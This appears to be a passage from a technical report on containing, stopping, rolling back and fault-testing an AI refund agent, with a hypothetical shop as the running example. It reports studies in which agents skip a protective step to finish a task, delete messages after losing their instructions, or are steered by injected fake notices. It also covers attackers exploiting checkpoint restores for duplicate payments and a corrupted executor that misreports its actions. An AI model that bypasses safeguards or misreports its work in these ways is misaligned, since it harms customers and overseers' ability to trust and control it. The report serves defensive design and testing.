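Tests have not shown that Simplex's formal guarantees carry over to AI agents. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) proposed a supervision layer with Simplex-style interceptors. The interceptors stopped the violations in replays of recorded failures, but the paper says that how to adapt system safety methods to agents driven by language models remains an open question. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of AI advice for industry, separates the model from an independent evaluator in the same way, but says it does not inherit Simplex's formal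 guarantees. The refund shop can use Simplex to limit its losses, but not to prove that every refund is right.

### Why the agent must not control its own mode

The shop could state the current mode in the agent's instructions, but the agent may lose those instructions. In one test in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an agent had instructions not to delete any messages and to wait for confirmation. A later summary of the conversation left out the instructions, and the agent deleted three messages.

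Agents may also drop a safeguard when it gets in the way of finishing a task. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs that required a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it. When that step failed, the agents carried on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random failures. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so someone checking only the result would have seen nothing wrong. In a separate experiment, the researchers observed 97 losses of protection without outside enforcement and none when software outside the agent enforced the safeguards.

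The gateway and the payment tool should therefore store the mode and enforce its limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that software restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and that agents never change their own privileges. If the refund agent could raise its own mode, a customer might trick it into doing so with a fake notice that the incident was over.

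The agent can safely ask for less authority, and it may notice a problem that no rule covers. But its request should apply only to the claim it is handling. Otherwise, a customer could stop refunds for everybody by writing something alarming.

A change of mode must also apply to work that is already queued. Shajari's design gives each state of the agent's authority a version number. If a trading system approves an order under version 41 and the agent's limits then shrink, creating version 42, the system rejects the old order when it comes up for execution. The refund shop could do the same with payments queued when the mode changes. The design also lets the agent regain authority when the evidence improves, but never above a ceiling set by a person. Shajari tested it with a simulated broker in one trading setup, which shows that the software can work but not how well it would suit other businesses.

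The gateway may also lose contact with whatever sets the mode. Sharma and Shah say that components must not treat the lost connection as permission to bypass control, so the gateway should drop to a lower mode after a short wait. They also recommend recording every degraded mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation. Without a record, the shop might see a week of small refunds and wrongly conclude that there were fewer large claims.

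### Switching down quickly and up slowly

If an agent enters and leaves a mode at the same threshold, it can switch back and forth many times an hour. Suppose the ledger copy's age varies between four and six minutes all morning. With a five-minute limit, the agent would stop or restart payments each time the age crossed it. Each switch would cancel waiting payments and call reviewers in or send them away.

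Separate thresholds for stopping and resuming prevent this. Engineers call the gap between them hysteresis. The shop stops automatic payments when the copy is more than five minutes old, but doesn't allow them again until it has stayed under two minutes old for half an hour. In the example, the agent would switch to proposals once and stay there until the ledger had properly recovered. The drawback is that some customers wait at least half an hour longer than necessary.

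The agent's good behaviour in a lower mode may also be weak evidence of how it will behave in a higher one, since an agent that can't pay refunds won't pay any wrong ones. Proposal mode helps because reviewers see what the agent would have paid. If they find no errors in 300 proposals, which takes 30 minutes, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

That rules out only a serious fault. To show that the error rate was below the 1 in 10,000 assumed earlier, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 proposals without finding an error, which would take 50 hours. The shop should therefore return to small refunds first, where mistakes cost less, and move up one mode at a time. When signals worsen, it can go straight to whichever mode the worst one requires. Restarting after a theft or other serious incident requires an investigation as well as good readings.

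### When stopping does harm

The agencies' advice to stop when uncertain can conflict with their advice to keep some functions running, because an agent that stopped completely whenever it was uncertain would keep none of them running.

The refund shop can reconcile the two by separating doubts about a claim from doubts about the agent. If the agent can't tell whether a customer returned her shoes, it stops work on that claim and continues with the others. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a suitable way to stop when data is missing or conflicting, in which the agent takes no action, gives a short explanation and immediately alerts a person. If the doubt is about the agent itself, the shop changes the mode for every claim.

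The shop can't always tell which kind of doubt it is dealing with. If the agent normally refers 5% of claims and suddenly refers 50%, the ledger or the agent has probably changed, even if each referral looks sensible. A sudden rise in the share of referred claims should therefore be one of the signals that trigger a lower mode.

Stopping can also leave a system in a worse state than continuing. Suppose the shop has another agent move a million order records to a new database table, deleting each batch from the old table after copying it. If the agent stops after 600,000 records, neither table is complete, and staff may be unable to find a customer's order. The migration may also have locked the table, so nobody can place an order until the lock is released. In this case, the system is in a safe state only if the migration is complete or the original table is intact.

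The best solution is to plan the task so that stopping is safe. For example, a shop moving records to a new table could copy them all, leave the old table untouched, and switch only after checking the new one. The agent could then stop at any point before the switch without affecting customers. If that isn't possible, the plan should mark points where the task can safely pause. If the agent has to stop between them, ordinary software should carry the task to the next one.

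The agent itself should continue only if the shop still trusts it enough. If someone has taken control of it, the shop could lose both tables by letting it finish. It would then be better to cut off the agent's access at once and accept a half-finished migration that staff can repair. The decision depends on which harm is easier to undo, and the people planning the migration can judge that better beforehand than a supervisor can during an alarm.

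### How many cases people can take

A plan to hand cases to people works only if enough people are available. Checking a refund that the agent has prepared takes 30 seconds, but suppose that handling a case from the beginning takes two minutes. If the agent hands over everything, the shop needs

10 cases a minute × 2 minutes = 20 reviewers,

all busy the whole time. If the agent handles 95% of cases and hands over 5%, only one reviewer is busy.

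In practice, one person would not be enough for that 5%, because cases arrive unevenly and she would have no spare time to catch up. Sharma and Shah cite a standard formula for the average wait when cases arrive at random and one person deals with them in order:

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)).

Here λ is the number of cases arriving per minute, E[S²] is the average of the squared handling time, and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the work requires. At 5%, ρ is 1 and the queue grows without limit. At 4%, ρ is 0.8, and if every case takes exactly two minutes, the average wait is four minutes. If nine cases in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 11, the average handling time is still two minutes, but the average wait rises to 13 minutes. Handling times are likely to vary like this because the agent keeps the easy cases and hands over the others.

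Suppose the shop has five reviewers. They can just keep up with 10 proposals a minute in proposal mode, but can handle only 2.5 complete cases a minute. After a 30-minute handover, they will have handled 75 of 300 claims, leaving 225 waiting. Back in normal mode, the agent can process five old claims a minute within its cap of 15 refunds a minute, so it will clear the backlog in 45 minutes. If the agent stops for eight hours overnight with nobody on duty, 4,800 claims will be waiting in the morning, and it will need 16 hours to catch up.

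The shop should decide in advance which reviewers to call in, which claims they will take first, and what to tell customers whose claims have to wait. If it can't find 20 reviewers, claims will queue in its lowest mode, and it should plan for that.

### The case against fallbacks

Some experienced engineers avoid fallbacks almost entirely. Gabrielson's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, published by AWS, argues that fallbacks are hard to test, can fail when needed and often make an outage worse. Because a fallback rarely runs, a bug in it can go unnoticed for months or years. Gabrielson also questions switching to a worse method when something is already going wrong.

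His main example is an Amazon outage from around 2001. The company's website showed delivery speeds for its products, which each web server kept in a cache, or temporary store. If a cache failed, its server queried the main database directly. This fallback worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up under the load and brought down the whole website. Warehouses relied on the same database, so order fulfilment stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing delivery speeds.

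Gabrielson defines a fallback as a different way to achieve the same result, and most of the refund agent's lower modes aren't fallbacks in this sense. When the payment tool refuses automatic payments, it doesn't try another way to pay. Fewer things can go wrong in a mode that only removes permissions. But handing every claim to staff is a fallback, and it could overload them just as Amazon's fallback overloaded the database.

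An overload can also outlast its cause. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. In Brooker's (2021) explanation, a brief fault creates a queue, the wait becomes so long that clients give up, and the system keeps working on requests that nobody is waiting for any more. This can continue indefinitely unless someone intervenes. Bronson and colleagues found that the root cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable.

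The refund shop's backlog could behave the same way. Suppose that after the incident, the agent still sends two complete cases a minute to the five reviewers, who together can handle 2.5. If each waiting customer writes again once an hour and reviewers treat every message as a new case, 225 waiting customers add 3.75 cases a minute. The backlog then grows even though the original fault is gone. With fewer than 30 customers waiting, the reviewers would have enough spare time to clear the backlog. Software that attaches repeat messages to the open case would stop them from adding to the backlog.

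When a fallback is essential, Gabrielson recommends using it as often as possible in normal operation. The refund shop already has a reason to send a random 5% of claims to a person. It could send them as proposals, which would take about a quarter of one reviewer's time. Each of the agent's ten compartments could spend one day in ten in the small-refunds mode. The shop could also hand over one compartment completely for an hour each week, which would keep two reviewers busy.

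Regular use also helps explain why Simplex is compatible with Gabrielson's advice. The 747's control laws made a good fallback partly because airlines had relied on them for decades. A new refund program that runs only in emergencies has no such record, even if it is simple.

Small rehearsals won't reveal every problem. Amazon's fallback worked until all the caches failed together, and a rehearsal with two reviewers doesn't show whether the shop can find twenty. The shop also needs to practise at full load, at a quiet time and with a way to end the exercise early. Even a full-load exercise will expose only the overloads it triggers, and Bronson and colleagues say that how to systematically protect systems against unknown metastable failures is still an open problem.

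## Stopping an agent, undoing its actions and restarting it

Handover and stop, the lowest of the refund agent's modes, requires more than shutting down the program that runs the agent. Suppose a supervisor shuts it down while 100 approved refunds are waiting in the payment tool's queue (an illustrative figure, like all the shop's figures). The tool will still pay them at 15 a minute, so $4,000 will leave the shop over the next seven minutes. Anyone who has copied the agent's token can still use it. If a scheduled job restarts the agent whenever it stops, it will soon be running again with the same notes and the same fault.

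Some agents have no running process most of the time, so there is usually nothing to end. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that stores each agent as a set of records in Git. A sleeping agent exists only as those records until a timer or an incoming message wakes it. To stop an agent permanently, an operator has to "retire" it. The system then deletes the agent's working directory and the record of its permissions, so that nothing can run as that agent again. It also retires every agent below that one in the hierarchy, starting with the deepest.

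### The emergency procedure

The shop's procedure could have six steps:

1. Block new actions. The payment tool rejects every new call from the agent and freezes its queue. At the cap of $600 a minute, delay costs the most here.
2. Revoke credentials and sessions. This covers the agent's token, the key that renews it, the tokens it has passed to helpers and any other key it could read. Open sessions need ending separately, because some services check a key only at login.
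3. Cut network access, in case the agent can reach a service that the shop forgot to list.
4. Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs, including timers and messages that would wake the agent later.
5. Preserve the logs, along with the agent's notes and files, before anyone deletes or restarts its machine.
6. Find out what the agent left half done.

Software can carry out most of these steps together. Under the SANS and AWS guidance, as Help Net Security describes it, containment acts on four layers at once: it revokes credentials and suspends sessions; blocks outgoing connections; disables tools and freezes the agent's state; and restricts data while increasing logging. When the agent crosses a set threshold, software suspends it without waiting for a person to confirm, because a warning won't make an agent reconsider as it might a person. The order of the steps matters more when staff carry them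 out by hand or when one fails.

Blocking new actions before cutting the network can also leave the shop with fewer unknown outcomes to investigate. An immediate cut during a payment would lose the tool's reply. Nearly all of the tool's replies arrive within three seconds, so waiting five seconds would prevent most of these losses. But if the agent is sending customers' details to a stranger, five seconds is too long, and the shop should cut the connection first.

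Evidence is easiest to preserve if it is saved somewhere safe as the agent runs. The guidance recommends sending every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can alter. That storage probably doesn't include the agent's working files or the contents of its computer's memory, which is why step 5 comes before any cleanup.

### One interrupted refund

Suppose the agent approves a $40 claim at 14:02 and the gateway sends the payment request, but the gateway's machine crashes before the reply arrives. The customer may or may not have her money.

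A write-ahead log limits the damage from such a crash. Before sending a payment, the gateway records the claim, amount, card and request number in storage that survives a crash. It adds the result when the reply comes. After the restart, one entry has no result, so the shop knows which claim to investigate. If the gateway logged each payment only after sending it, a crash between the two steps would leave no record of the claim in the log.

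The log can't say whether the money moved. Eisenach and colleagues make this point about their own system, which also records each effect before starting it. Acting on the outside world and recording the result remain two operations, and a crash can fall between them. The shop therefore has to compare its log with the payment tool's records and the ledger:

| Intention in the log | Payment in the tool's records | Entry in the ledger | What the shop does |
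|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Checks that the customer has had her email |
| Yes | Yes | No | Adds the missing entry |
| Yes | No | No | Holds the claim, then resends it with the same request number |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Investigates a possible theft, since the payment bypassed the gateway |

A payment missing from the tool's records may only be late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* contrasts a blind retry, which creates a duplicate payment, with reconciliation, which treats the outcome as unknown until there is evidence from the service. At the refund shop, reconciliation might make a customer wait an extra hour for her $40, but that is better than paying her twice.

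Resending a claim is safe only because the payment is idempotent, and the tool must store the request number, or idempotency key, for longer than the interruption lasts. If it deletes numbers after 24 hours and the shop resends a claim after a long weekend, the customer could be paid twice, for a total of $80.

### Why restoring a checkpoint can pay twice

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, such as its conversation and files, that it can return to after a failure. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports restoring a sandbox's files and running programs to an earlier state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. Saving a checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, but the system avoids adding this delay by saving while the model is generating text.

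Restoring the agent's state doesn't recover money it has already paid out. If the refund agent goes back to 14:01, before it approved the claim, it no longer remembers sending the payment and will try to send it again. The request number prevents a second payment only if it is the same on both attempts.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether returning an agent to a checkpoint could make it repeat a payment, using a simulated bank that rejected repeated request numbers. In all ten trials where the agent returned to a checkpoint after a transfer, it generated a new number and the bank paid again. In ten trials without a checkpoint, the bank never paid twice. The test was small and used one model, but the cause is general, because language models don't always produce the same text even at their most predictable setting. An attacker who receives payments and also runs a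 service that the agent calls, such as one that confirms receipts, can exploit this by making the agent crash just after each payment. The duplicates are hard to spot in an audit because each has its own request number.

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 popular frameworks for building agents and found reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems with all of them. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a call would take effect exactly once. The refund shop avoids the problem because its gateway, not the model, derives the number from the claim.

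Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back permissions the agent has already used. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, an agent received a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, deleted the data, and was then restored to the point just after the approval. An employee could then direct it to delete a different customer's data with the same approval. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, and never when the server kept its own list of used approvals. The refund shop's payment tool needs such a list for staff approvals of refunds above $200.

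### Sagas

A longer task may fail after several of its steps have succeeded. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for this problem in 1987. It divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one that nobody can simply erase. After a failure, the compensations run in reverse order, as *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) summarises it. A refund might have four steps:

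1. Set aside $40 of the daily budget. To compensate, release it.
2. Remove the loyalty points that the purchase earned. To compensate, restore them.
3. Pay the customer $40. To compensate, ask for the money back.
4. Email her a confirmation. To compensate, send a correction.

If the customer has closed her card and the payment fails, the shop restores the points and then releases the budget. If the payment succeeds but the email fails, the shop should keep trying to send the email, since it makes no sense to ask for the $40 back. The payment is the hardest step to compensate, so it should come after every step that might fail permanently. Compensations need request numbers too, or a crash halfway through them could give the customer her points twice.

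Agents make sagas harder because they choose their steps as they go. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) handles this by logging each completed action. When a step fails, RAC retries it and then asks the model for another way to do it. If neither works, it looks up a compensation for every logged action and reverses each action only after reversing those that depended on it. Asking the model for alternatives may suit a travel booking, but at the refund shop it would encourage the improvised store credit and split refunds that the gateway is meant to stop.

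### What can be undone, and by whom

The shop has already ranked the agent's actions partly by whether it can undo them. For recovery, an action is reversible, such as adding a note to an order; compensable, such as making a wrong payment; or irreversible, such as leaking an address.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose stricter definitions, with five classes from R0 to R4. R0 is for actions that only read. An R1 action is one that the agent's owner can reverse exactly, which requires that:

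- somebody has recorded the earlier state in full;
- whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without another person's help;
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

R2 actions leave a limited difference that the owner has agreed to accept, and the two highest classes cover worse cases. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, and so is any call the software doesn't recognise. A refund doesn't qualify as R1, because the shop can't get its money back without the customer's cooperation.

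Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings of how hard it is to reverse the actions of 536 tools that agents use. They put 333 in R0, and 115 of the other 203 in R4. These proportions are tentative. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI model. Of the 148 he rated, he agreed with the draft on 75 and rated 67 as harder to reverse than the draft did. A team that sorts its own tools should therefore expect disagreements about borderline cases, and choose the stricter class when it can't resolve them.

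Their experiments also show that undoing an agent's actions can destroy other people's work. In one, an agent edited a file, someone else added legitimate work to it, and restoring the saved copy erased that addition. Merging the two versions preserved it when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping changes. In another, deleting a database table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends giving each agent task an identifier that is passed to every system the task touches, so that an operator can revert that task's changes without undoing another agent's. At the refund shop, restoring this morning's copy of the whole ledger would erase every legitimate payment recorded since.

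By default, Waghmare and Sufi's software asks for approval of everything from R2 upwards. To estimate the effect, they replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two public tests. The software would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a specific action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. It caught the 11 extra cases because it treats a web request as a possible leak once the agent has read data. But it would also have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, about as often as the simpler rule.

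With those settings, a person would have to approve every refund. The shop should consider how serious an action is as well as whether it can be reversed, since Waghmare and Sufi don't intend reversibility to replace that judgement. A wrong $40 refund is hard to recover but costs little, so the agent can issue refunds of that size without approval. Deleting a customer's account should always wait for a person.

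A delay can protect the shop from actions that it can't reverse, without making anyone approve them. Suppose the payment tool holds every refund for h minutes before releasing it, and the shop needs T minutes to notice a fault and freeze the queue. Only refunds requested in the first T − h minutes get out, so

maximum loss = payments per minute × (T − h) × amount per payment,

or nothing if h is at least T. At 15 refunds a minute and $40 each, with 30 minutes to notice, a ten-minute hold reduces the maximum loss from $18,000 to $12,000. A 30-minute hold reduces it to zero, but every honest customer then waits half an hour. The hold is useful only if the emergency procedure freezes the queue, and not just the agent.

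### LogAct

The write-ahead log at the refund shop belongs to the gateway, which knows in advance every action the agent can take. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, present a design for agents that may run any code they write. The researchers, who work at Meta, first explain why standard recovery methods don't fit such agents:

| Method | What it assumes | Why agents break the assumption |
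|---|---|---|
| Write-ahead log | Transactions have a known form, with a way to undo or repeat each one | An action can be any piece of code |
| Replicated state machine, in which several machines run the same commands in the same order | Each machine has a full copy of the data, and the same commands always give the same result | Agents change outside systems, and their models are unpredictable |
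| Checkpoint | The state is local and software can save it | Nobody can save the whole outside world |
| Durable workflow, which records each step's result and replays it after a crash | A developer has written out the steps and compensations beforehand | The model chooses each step as it goes |

In LogAct, an agent works by adding entries to a shared log and reading them, in a cycle of four stages:

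1. Inferring: a component called the driver asks the model what to do next and writes the proposed action to the log as an intention.
2. Voting: one or more voters examine the intention and record their votes. A voter can be a set of rules or another language model.
3. Deciding: the decider counts the votes under a policy that an administrator has set, and writes either a commit or an abort.
4. Executing: after a commit, the executor carries out the action and writes down the result, which starts the next cycle.

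Each component may write only certain kinds of entry to the log. The executor runs code that a model wrote, so it is the component most likely to go wrong, but it can't write votes or commits. It also has to run in a separate environment from the voters, or the code could rewrite them to approve everything. If the executor becomes corrupted, it may misreport what it has done. The log would still contain what the decider committed, so an investigator could compare that with the real state of the system.

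Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the voters on AgentDojo, the set of everyday tasks and injected instructions on which others had tested CaMeL. They used an unnamed model from 2024:

| Setup | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model, no voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 seconds |
| Same model, rules as the only voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 seconds |
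| Same model, rules and a model as voters | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 seconds |
| Newer leading model, no voters | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 seconds |

The rules stopped every harmful action. The 1.4% of attacks that weren't stopped affected only the text of the model's answer, so there was no action to block. But the rules also blocked many useful actions. Adding a second voter, a language model that could overrule the rules, restored most of the lost work. Overall, the safeguards lowered the task completion rate by three percentage points and increased the time taken by 82%.

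These results illustrate the design better than they predict how well it would protect a shop. The researchers had a language model write the rules using the 2024 model's runs on the test, so the rules were in effect written with knowledge of the answers. Nobody had adapted the attacks to the voters, and since either voter's approval was enough, an attacker would only have had to persuade the second one. The newer model resisted every attack without any help and completed more tasks, although the researchers note that its developers may have trained it on this public test.

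### LogAct's crash-recovery test

After a crash, LogAct's executor logs that it has restarted. It doesn't repeat its last action, because that might make a payment or delete something twice. The driver then prompts the model, which can propose actions to read the log, inspect the outside systems, and then finish or undo the interrupted work. These proposals go through the voters like any others. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this semantic recovery.

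In one test, an agent had to compute a checksum, a short code that changes if the data changes, for each of 2,000 folders. The task was repeated until a run took longer than three minutes, which happened on the eighth run, and that agent was stopped after it had finished 1,184 folders. A second agent read the first one's intentions, counted the results in the output file and worked out that 816 folders remained. It also noticed that the original code searched the folders very inefficiently. After investigating for about 31 seconds, it processed the remaining folders in 0.36 seconds with better code, without repeating any work.

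This demonstration is impressive, but it was one run of a task that was easy to resume safely, because computing a checksum twice does no harm and the output file showed exactly how far the first agent had got. The researchers had told the recovery agent to look for causes of the slowdown. They also set the decider to approve everything automatically, so the test didn't show whether voters would catch a bad recovery plan.

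Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee semantic recovery will restore a clean state, because a model can receive too many different inputs to test them all. A model carrying out the recovery may misread the log, just as it might misread a claim. The refund shop should leave interrupted payments to ordinary software, which can follow the reconciliation table every time. A model would be more useful after a failure nobody planned for, such as a half-finished database migration, where it could investigate and propose repairs for a person to approve.

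### Other systems for undoing an agent's work

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the action beforehand. Their system therefore let an agent act first, gave the user a way to undo the result, and restricted access where undo wasn't possible. To undo an action, the system could have a language model write a reverse action, with no guarantee that it would work, or use a database's own rollback or Git's saved versions, which did provide a guarantee. However, holding a database transaction open until the user decides can make other users wait. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure how often either kind of undo works.

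*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of undo for agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Before trying a repair of up to 20 commands, STRATUS records the state of the system. Afterwards, it checks whether the fault has become more severe, using a weighted count of alerts, broken service promises and unhealthy machines. If it has, ordinary software reverses the commands, most recent first, and the agent tries something else. STRATUS refuses any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

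Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems (69.2%) in one test and 9 of 18 (50.0%) in another. In the first test, it solved only two problems (15.4%) when it had a single attempt, and three (23.1%) when it could retry but not undo the failed attempt's changes. The sample is small, but the difference is large and suggests that undo can make an agent more effective as well as safer. The second result is weaker evidence because, in eight of those problems, STRATUS took advantage of an artificial fault that disappeared when it restarted the affected component, which a real fault might not do.

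The guarantee that STRATUS never leaves a system worse than it found it depends on undo restoring the earlier state exactly and on only one agent making changes at a time. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is hard where outside parties are involved. The severity score also covers only what someone chose to count, so a repair that cleared every alert by deleting customers' orders might look like an improvement.

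Newer systems mostly try to handle external effects that a checkpoint doesn't capture. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Planarian, which saves local state and records a compensating action for each remote change. This works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. *POLAR* (2026) works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so that the person approving the action can inspect the sequence first. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes Crab, which gives a restored agent the stored replies to its earlier calls so that it doesn't repeat them. Zheng and colleagues propose having a model compare each call after a restore with the log and block any that differ in substance, such as a payment to a new recipient, but they haven't built this yet.

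*DART* (2026) warns that all of these systems need saved state to recover soundly, but that saved state isn't enough when later work already depends on the step that failed. For example, if the refund agent's wrong payment has already gone into the month's accounts, reversing the payment alone leaves the accounts wrong.

### Bringing the agent back

Once the shop has stopped the agent and settled its interrupted work, it can rebuild the agent from a known-good version. It restores the model, the instructions, the list of tools and the gateway's rules together, since a fault may come from any of them. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies that use agents to plan for kill switches, rollback to the last known safe state, and secure decommissioning.

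An older version of an agent may seem safe only because nobody had attacked it yet. If a fake notice from head office fooled the agent on Tuesday, it would probably fool Monday's version too. The shop should run the rebuilt agent on the claim that caused the incident, using a test account for payments, and add a new rule if the agent fails again.

The agent's memory needs separate treatment, because a planted instruction saved in its notes will take effect again after the restart, even if the software is clean. For the refund agent, the simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the notes as evidence and then delete them. The shop loses little, because the agent starts each claim afresh and the orders are in the database. An agent halfway through a month-long software project would lose much more. Its owner could instead delete only the entries that came from the suspect source and any summaries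 or decisions based on them, but this requires provenance labels on the notes.

Even accurate notes can become false when an operator reverses what they describe. Suppose the shop cancels a queued refund, but the agent's notes still record it as paid. The agent will tell the customer that her money is on its way. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns of such stale notes and treats the choice of what should be kept after a recovery as a separate problem. *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps a memory of earlier attempts when it restores an agent, so that the agent can use what it learned from them. The owner can keep these lessons and still avoid stale notes by saving only general lessons, after a person has read them, and making the agent look up facts about orders again.

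Anyone planning such a clean-up has little evidence to rely on. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it took.

The shop should issue new credentials only after it has rebuilt the agent, so that the compromised version never receives them. It needs to replace every key the agent could read, not just the ones it is known to have used. Restoring a backup can also bring back old permissions. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a backup, and the token could no longer be revoked. After any restore, the shop should try the old keys and confirm that they fail.

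Access then comes back in steps, through the degraded modes and one compartment at a time, with a person approving the restart. The shop should finish the interrupted claims before the agent pays any new ones. The customer from 14:02 may write again to ask about her $40, and an agent without its old notes could open a second claim for her. The payment tool would not recognise that claim as a repeat because it would have a new request number. Only an up-to-date ledger entry for the first payment would stop the agent from paying her twice.

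## Testing whether containment and recovery work

The refund shop now has caps, circuit breakers, degraded modes and a recovery procedure, most of which it should rarely need. It can't wait for real failures to find out whether these safeguards work. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) makes the same point about communication faults, many of which are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for on a live system. Engineers instead use fault injection, which means causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds.

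### Planning a test

Netflix developed a form of fault injection called chaos engineering. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* describes the method in four steps. Engineers choose a measurable output that shows the system is working normally, predict that it will stay the same in both a test group and a control group, introduce a realistic fault, and look for a difference between the groups.

Netflix viewers should still be able to watch videos when the service that remembers where they stopped watching fails. To test this, the platform described in *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) makes calls to that service fail for a random 1% of users, then checks whether they start fewer videos than a comparison group of another 1%.

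*Chaos Engineering* (2017), an earlier account of the method, recommends measuring at the boundary between the system and its users. For the refund agent, that means checking bank transfers and sent emails as well as logs. Netflix mainly wanted its service to stay available, but the shop also has to specify what must never happen.

A test of the frozen ledger might go like this (all the shop's figures are illustrative):

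1. State what must remain true. Nobody receives two payments for one claim, the agent makes no automatic payments once its ledger copy is more than five minutes old, and every claim reaches a queue or a person.
2. Introduce one fault. A tester stops updates to the ledger copy that one compartment reads, and changes nothing else.
3. Watch the whole system, including the other nine compartments, the reviewers' queue and the alarms.
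4. Stop at a preset limit. The test ends after 30 minutes, at the first duplicate payment, or when ten customers are waiting. Software separate from the agent and its gateway enforces this.

The tester should also record which safeguard acted. If the gateway fails to change the agent's mode but the payment tool blocks the duplicate payment, no money is lost. The test has still found a broken safeguard, and the shop has been relying on the payment tool without knowing it.

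Changing only one thing is harder with an agent because each run can take a different path. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a testing program that alters one tool response and keeps the rest the same, so that a developer can trace a change in behaviour to the injected fault. After making a fix, the developer repeats the same fault. The model may still choose differently by chance, so one successful rerun is weak evidence that the fix works.

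### Which faults to inject

Reports of past failures can help the shop choose which faults to test. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from public projects that connect agents to tools. Of the failures they used to design their tests, 91% were permanent, meaning that they recurred until someone fixed the cause. About 71% produced an explicit error, and 19% returned wrong content without one. A tester who injected only brief time-outs would miss most of what people report, although the researchers acknowledge that public reports over-represent lasting faults. Silent faults deserve their own tests because they leave the agent with no error to reflect on, as *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) notes.

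The shop's list should cover inputs, identity and reasoning, separately and together:

| Fault | What must still hold | Where to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger copy stops updating | Nobody is paid twice, and the agent switches to proposals | One compartment in production |
| The payment tool pays but its reply is lost | Each claim gets one payment | A copy |
| A complaint contains a fake head-office notice | The agent makes at most one payment, to the original card | A copy |
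| A thief uses a copied token at full speed | Payments stay under the cap and stop after revocation | A copy |
| The identity service goes silent | Payments wait, and revoked tokens stay blocked | One compartment in production |
| An altered agent gives in to threats but cites the damaged-goods policy | Test claims expose it, and it switches to read-only | A copy |
| The agent's written reasoning arrives blank | The monitor does not treat a blank as a clean result | One compartment in production |
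| The ledger copy stops updating during an identity outage | Payments resume only after both have recovered | A copy, then one compartment |
| A thief steals a token during an identity outage | The payment tool can block the token by itself | A copy |
| The altered agent also has an old ledger copy | The agent switches to read-only, and staff see the original ledger | A copy |
| All three: an old ledger copy, a stolen token and the altered agent | The agent stops, and staff can still reach sound records | A copy |

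Combinations of faults soon become too numerous to test. With five input faults, three identity faults and three reasoning faults, there are 11 single-fault tests, 39 pairs of faults of different kinds and 45 sets of three with one fault of each kind. The shop should start with pairs in which one fault weakens the defence against the other, such as a theft when the identity service can't revoke tokens.

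Either a stale ledger or an identity outage is enough to put the agent in proposal mode. If both occur and the identity service recovers first, the agent will start paying from old records if the software simply restores the previous mode. The test of this combination therefore has to continue until both faults have ended, and the shop should run it once with each fault ending first.

*MA-Mesh* (2026) tests combinations of faults by interrupting agents and corrupting their prompts and messages. It draws each fault at random, independently of the others, but real faults often share a cause. For example, a network failure might cut off both the ledger and the identity service, so independent draws would make the two fail together less often than they do in practice.

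### In production or on a copy

*Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly favors tests on live traffic, because systems behave differently under real use. According to Basiri and colleagues, Netflix limits the risk by running experiments only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are around to respond. All experiments together may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region, and none may run while Netflix is moving traffic away from a region in trouble. The platform automatically stops an experiment if it hurts too many customers. Netflix's usual monitoring data was about five minutes old, so the engineers built a separate feed that updates every second.

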